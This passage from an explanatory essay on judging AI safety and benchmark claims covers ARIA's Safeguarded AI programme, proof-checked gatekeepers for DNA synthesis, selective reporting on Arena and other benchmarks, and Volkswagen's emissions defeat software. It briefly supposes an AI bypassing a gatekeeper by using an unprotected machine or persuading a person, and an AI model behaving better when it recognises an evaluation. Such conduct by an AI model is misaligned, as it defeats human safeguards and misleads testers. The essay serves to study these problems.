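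ARIA then changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled work on the specialised AI because general models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. He wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that those models would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the specialised AI went to the tools.

ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, though it let the existing projects finish. Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann (2026) adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

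By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, they range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The work on physical systems that ARIA highlights is still preparatory. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses for the approach. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

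ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress and does not say that world models proved unworkable. Still, it has moved from the kind of problem where Dickson's objections are strongest to software, where they are weakest because software already consists of symbols. Dickson had also expected AI to help more with finding proofs than with modelling the world, and the revised thesis partly supports this. ARIA expects AI agents to produce proofs on a huge scale, while trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to check carefully. But it also plans to have AI help write the models, so Dickson's doubts about modelling may prove too pessimistic.

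### Proving one component

Steve Omohundro, another author of the 2024 paper, defends a narrower version of the DNA proposal in a comment on Ammann's article. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper between the AI and the synthesis machine would refuse everything else. The proof would only have to show that the machine makes only sequences on the list, not which sequences are safe for humans.

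The inputs to such a gatekeeper can be fully specified, because each is a string of the letters A, C, G and T up to some maximum length. There are about 10¹²⁰ strings of 200 letters, far too many to test. A proof can cover them all because the program looks up every string in the same way and refuses any it does not find. Verification can therefore be possible even when the number of inputs is very large. A language model is harder to verify partly because nobody can write down exactly which answers are acceptable, whereas the gatekeeper's requirement fits in one sentence.

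The claimed set here contains every input the gatekeeper can receive, so P(input outside X) is zero, even if a hostile AI chooses the inputs. Engineers have already built software with proofs of this kind. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers. These components protected several systems, including a manned helicopter.

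A proof about the gatekeeper would not show that the board's list is right. The board might approve a harmful sequence by mistake, or several harmless ones that a customer could join into something dangerous. The proof would also be about a program, and Dickson asks how anybody can know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof and has no hidden defects or back doors. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks to link the proof to a particular system, but agrees that these depend on hardware that nobody has tampered with.

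The AI could also bypass the gatekeeper by sending its order to an unprotected machine or persuading a person to do so. To rule that out, the proof would need a world model that includes all the other synthesis machines and the people who operate them.

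## How to tell when a test set was chosen to look good

Bak and Tran reported every speed range they tried for ACAS Xu, including the unsafe ones. Readers usually see only one claimed set and its result, and have to judge whether an equally reasonable set would have given a much worse result. Cases from chatbots, forecasting and car emissions suggest what to look for.

### Testing 27 versions on a chatbot leaderboard

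Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the strengths of the two models. It finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them.

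Users write the prompts on Chatbot Arena, so companies can't pick easy ones, but some companies could choose which model to enter after seeing how several had scored. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the anonymous models that appeared on the site from January to March 2025. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none. Companies did not have to publish these scores. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

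Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each is an estimate from a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a single score has a 97.5% chance of being less than 1.96 standard deviations too high. The chance that this is true of all 27 is 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. So half the time, the best score is at least 1.96 standard deviations too high. The average excess grows with the number of variants:

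| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If the margin is the usual 95% range, each score has a standard deviation of a little under 11 points, and the best of 27 copies would on average score about 21 points above the model's true score.

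Arena replied, correctly, that the difference between the copies was within the expected error, but a company that enters two copies can still publish the luckier score. Arena also rejected a simulation in the paper, in which private testing added 100 points or more, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The paper's figures are hard to reconcile, since it gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about five points and a gain of about ten points for 27 variants.

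Arena pointed out that this kind of luck fades as new votes come in. If a score based on 3,000 votes is ten points too high, another 3,000 votes should cut the excess to about five. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove the excess entirely.

Luck cannot explain what happened with Llama 4, however. Meta's launch announcement, reproduced in Willison's *llama 4*, gave a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the version Meta released ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). More votes would not have corrected this, because voters probably did prefer that model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI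 scientist, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that results were "fudged a little bit" (The Decoder, *you certainly dont tell a researcher like me what to do*).

Companies can also train on prompts like those Arena's users write. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena. The gain on other tasks was limited. Arena objected that the result may not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge.

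Arena has since tightened its rules. As of April 2026, its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is that a score from private testing is preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. A company that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Once the test of a public model has begun, companies can't stop it.

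Companies may still test several private variants without publishing the scores. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that this did not address the paper's point, since a company can choose that model after seeing all the scores. Arena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is reasonable if the final score comes from fresh votes. But readers don't know how many variants a company tried. An earlier version of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but the current version promises only portions of the data.

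### Reporting only some of the data sets

A researcher can get a similar effect with a single model by choosing which tests to report. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how large this effect could be. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 public data sets, covering subjects such as tourism and road traffic. For each method, they looked for small groups of data sets on which it outperformed the other methods.

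With four data sets, the number that most studies reported, 46% of the methods could look like the best and 77% could rank in the top three, depending on which four were chosen. With three data sets, the figures were 54% and 92%. Even with six, 77% could reach the top three. A researcher can choose four data sets from 13 in 715 ways, so one who wants a favourable group has many to try. One method, Informer, could come first on a suitable choice of up to five data sets, although it ranked anywhere from first to last on individual data sets.

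These figures show what was possible in forecasting research at the time, not how many researchers cherry-picked. Roque and colleagues also use "cherry-picking" for an unrepresentative choice made at random. Reporting results on more data sets helps with both the deliberate and the random kind. The risk of wrongly naming a method as the best fell by about 40% when the number of data sets went from three to six.

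*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives an earlier example using an obviously poor method, which compares data series after discarding the first quarter of each one. The method beat the ordinary comparison on all 20 selected data sets, but a test on the whole archive confirmed that it was a bad idea. The paper notes that outsiders have essentially no way to know whether researchers chose their data sets before or after seeing the results.

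Testers of language models have the same freedom. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and ran 15 models on a selection of them. In 29.5% of the pairs of models, the one that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sport. A company with a model in one of those pairs could therefore beat the other model or lose to it, depending on which subject it reported. The paper also assembled English tests of 1,000 questions in four ways, and a model's accuracy varied by 3.4 percentage points on average. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) likewise found that the ranking on Arena differs substantially with the category of prompt.

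Developers leave most benchmarks out of their reports. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected the scores that developers had reported for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks. They found only 10.3% of the possible scores, or about 15 per version. Many of the gaps have innocent explanations. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that leading models have nearly reached the maximum on some older tests, so their scores on those tests are not very informative. A developer may also skip a test because of its cost or because the result would be unflattering, and the published table looks the same in each case.

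### Software that detected an emissions test

Volkswagen could not choose the test or which results to report. To sell a diesel car in the United States, it had to show in a standard laboratory test that the car met limits on nitrogen oxide emissions. During the test, the car's wheels turn on rollers, the driver follows a published schedule of speeds, and the steering wheel hardly moves, so software can easily recognise that the car is being tested.

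Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the software was in four-cylinder diesel cars from as early as model year 2009. More laboratory tests on the same driving schedule would have produced more good results.

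In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the difference when they measured high emissions from Volkswagen diesels outside the laboratory. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after this study raised questions. The EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015. It also told manufacturers that it would add checks for such software to its own tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

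Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. The car carries portable instruments through town, countryside and motorway. Traffic, weather and the exact route vary within limits, so the car can't be programmed to recognise one fixed schedule. A manufacturer could still design a car to behave well only within those limits.

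A language model that behaves better when it recognises an evaluation causes the same problem for testers, even if nobody intended it. In both cases, the test inputs may be a fair sample of real use in every other respect.

### Seven checks

These episodes suggest questions to ask about any claimed set, along with the evidence needed to answer them:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the developer fix the set before seeing results? | A dated description, held by somebody else, from before the first run |
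| How many sets or versions did the developer try? | A log of every run, including abandoned ones |
| Who chose the set, and who could add cases? | Names, funding, and a list of who saw the cases in advance |
| Does the result change if a limit moves slightly? | Results for somewhat wider and narrower sets |
| Could a system fail these cases? | Results for a system with known faults |
| What did the developer leave out, and why? | A list of exclusions, with reasons and their share of real use |
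| Do the results match what happens in use? | Later measurements by the same standard, preferably by outsiders |

Volkswagen's laboratory results would have passed most of these checks. Regulators chose the test, fixed it in advance and applied it to every manufacturer, and cars could fail it. Only data from the road revealed the problem. Similarly, the clearest evidence about the experimental Maverick came from testing the model that people could download. But field data arrive only after people have bought the car or started using the model, so the other checks are still worth making before release.

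The number of attempts affects the mathematics of a clean result. By the rule of three, 100 random prompts without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3%, with a 5% risk that this limit is too low. Suppose a developer runs 20 separate sets of 100 prompts and reports only a clean one. If the true rate is just over 3%, the chance that at least one set is clean is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep the risk at 5%, a reader who knows that the developer tried k sets of n prompts should use the limit

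(3 + ln k) / n.

For the best of 20 sets, this gives about 6%, twice the usual limit. Pooling all 2,000 prompts would be better, because about 60 of them would have shown failures. A reader who doesn't know how many sets were tried cannot make either correction.

Selection happens even if every company submits one model and hides nothing, because readers look at the top of the table. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 173 models' results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. Two models shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks and ranked the models again, and estimated that luck had raised the leading score by 0.9 percentage points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The estimate treats the 500 tasks as a random sample from a larger population, though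 other ways of resampling gave broadly similar results.

Moving a limit, as Bak and Tran did with the minimum speed, is often the easiest check. The equivalent for a leaderboard is to remove a few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes that most influenced the ranking. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset changed which model came first. In both of those votes, the model that moved up had lost to a far weaker one.

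A change of this kind doesn't show that somebody chose the set dishonestly. Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes to remove, and the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, had nearly equal scores, so it is sensible to conclude that they were tied. Likewise, most systems fail on some inputs, so a proof's limits will often lie close to a failure. It then matters how many deployment inputs fall outside those limits, and whether the developer had a reason for choosing them that doesn't depend on the result.

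A test set can also be too easy to reveal anything, like OpenAI's fixed prompts about extremism, which no model had failed. A tester can check for this by running a deliberately weakened system on the same cases. If the weakened system also gets a perfect score, the tested system's perfect score is no evidence of safety.

It may be hard to find out who controls a test set. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed were not told this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had been reading the scores as results on problems the company had not seen.

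### When a narrow set is justified

Often a proof is possible only for a narrow set of inputs. The proofs about TaxiNet's steering, for example, cover only images that a particular generator could produce, but later work can extend them.

Narrow sets also make comparisons fairer. If two companies each test their model on their own customers' questions, a difference in score may come from the customers. If both use the same 500 tasks, the difference comes from the models or from luck. A small, carefully made set can also rank models more stably than a large open one. MT-bench has 80 questions, written to separate strong models from weak ones, and uses experts as judges. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of MT-bench's 3,355 votes to change the leader. But MT-bench compared only six models, so wider gaps between them may explain some of this stability.

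A narrow test set may be more relevant to a buyer with a single purpose. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* assembled a test for a legal chatbot from questions that required legal knowledge and reasoning. The top model on that test was not the top model on a general mixture of subjects. A law firm would have good reason to prefer the narrower test.

Accurate labelling is the strongest argument for allowing narrow sets, but the label has to tell readers what they need to know. "Safe at own speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second" is true and useful, and a reader can see that it does not cover a slow drone. Meta did label the model that scored 1,417 as an "experimental chat version", but few readers could have guessed from those words that the model they were about to download would rank 32nd. A label such as "a different model, tuned to win votes, which we are not releasing" would have prevented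 the misunderstanding. Labels also get lost when other people repeat a result, so the limits belong in the same sentence as the claim.

### What the remedies cost

If an organisation keeps its test cases secret, developers can't train on them or tune a system to pass them. But outsiders can't examine them either, so they have to trust that the organisation included difficult cases and marked the answers correctly. The cases may also not stay secret for long. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the tester sends, as Singh and colleagues note about Arena, so the organisation has to keep writing new cases. Xu and colleagues stress that luck inflates the best score on a private test in the same way as on a public one. Testing the winner again on fresh cases corrects this, but some cases have to be set aside for it, which makes the first round less precise.

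Having someone independent select the cases removes the most obvious motive for choosing easy ones. But outsiders know less about the system and may miss weaknesses that its own engineers would think of. They also need funding, and may not stay independent if it comes from the developer. One compromise, which SAE International has proposed for driverless cars, is for the developer to submit its own cases and for an assessor to vary them and add others. The developer then has to pay for tests it did not plan, and may dispute whether the added cases are relevant.

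Advance registration takes fewer resources. The developer deposits a dated description of the test set, the system version and the scoring rules before running anything. If the plan turns out to be flawed, the developer must either follow it anyway or depart from it publicly, as OpenAI's team did when it replaced its forecasts for GPT-5.4. A developer can still register an easy test set, or register 20 sets and publicise only one. Such selection is harder to hide if the registry is public and lists every entry, with or without a result.

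With random draws, the developer declares a domain and freezes the system, and an assessor then picks cases from the domain by lot. Neither side can favour particular cases, and the rule of three applies to the result. Somebody first has to describe the domain well enough to draw from it, which is feasible for speeds and distances but much harder for conversations. The developer can still declare a convenient domain. A random sample also contains few rare dangers, and a small one gives imprecise results. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that ten questions from a collection of reasoning tasks were too few to rank two models reliably unless their accuracy differed by almost 15 percentage points.

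Tests with varying conditions are also harder to repeat. A car that fails on a cold day in heavy traffic might pass a week later, and its manufacturer could reasonably complain that a competitor had an easier trip. Regulators can allow for this with a tolerance, but that weakens the requirement. When the European road test became compulsory, a new car model could pass it while emitting up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.
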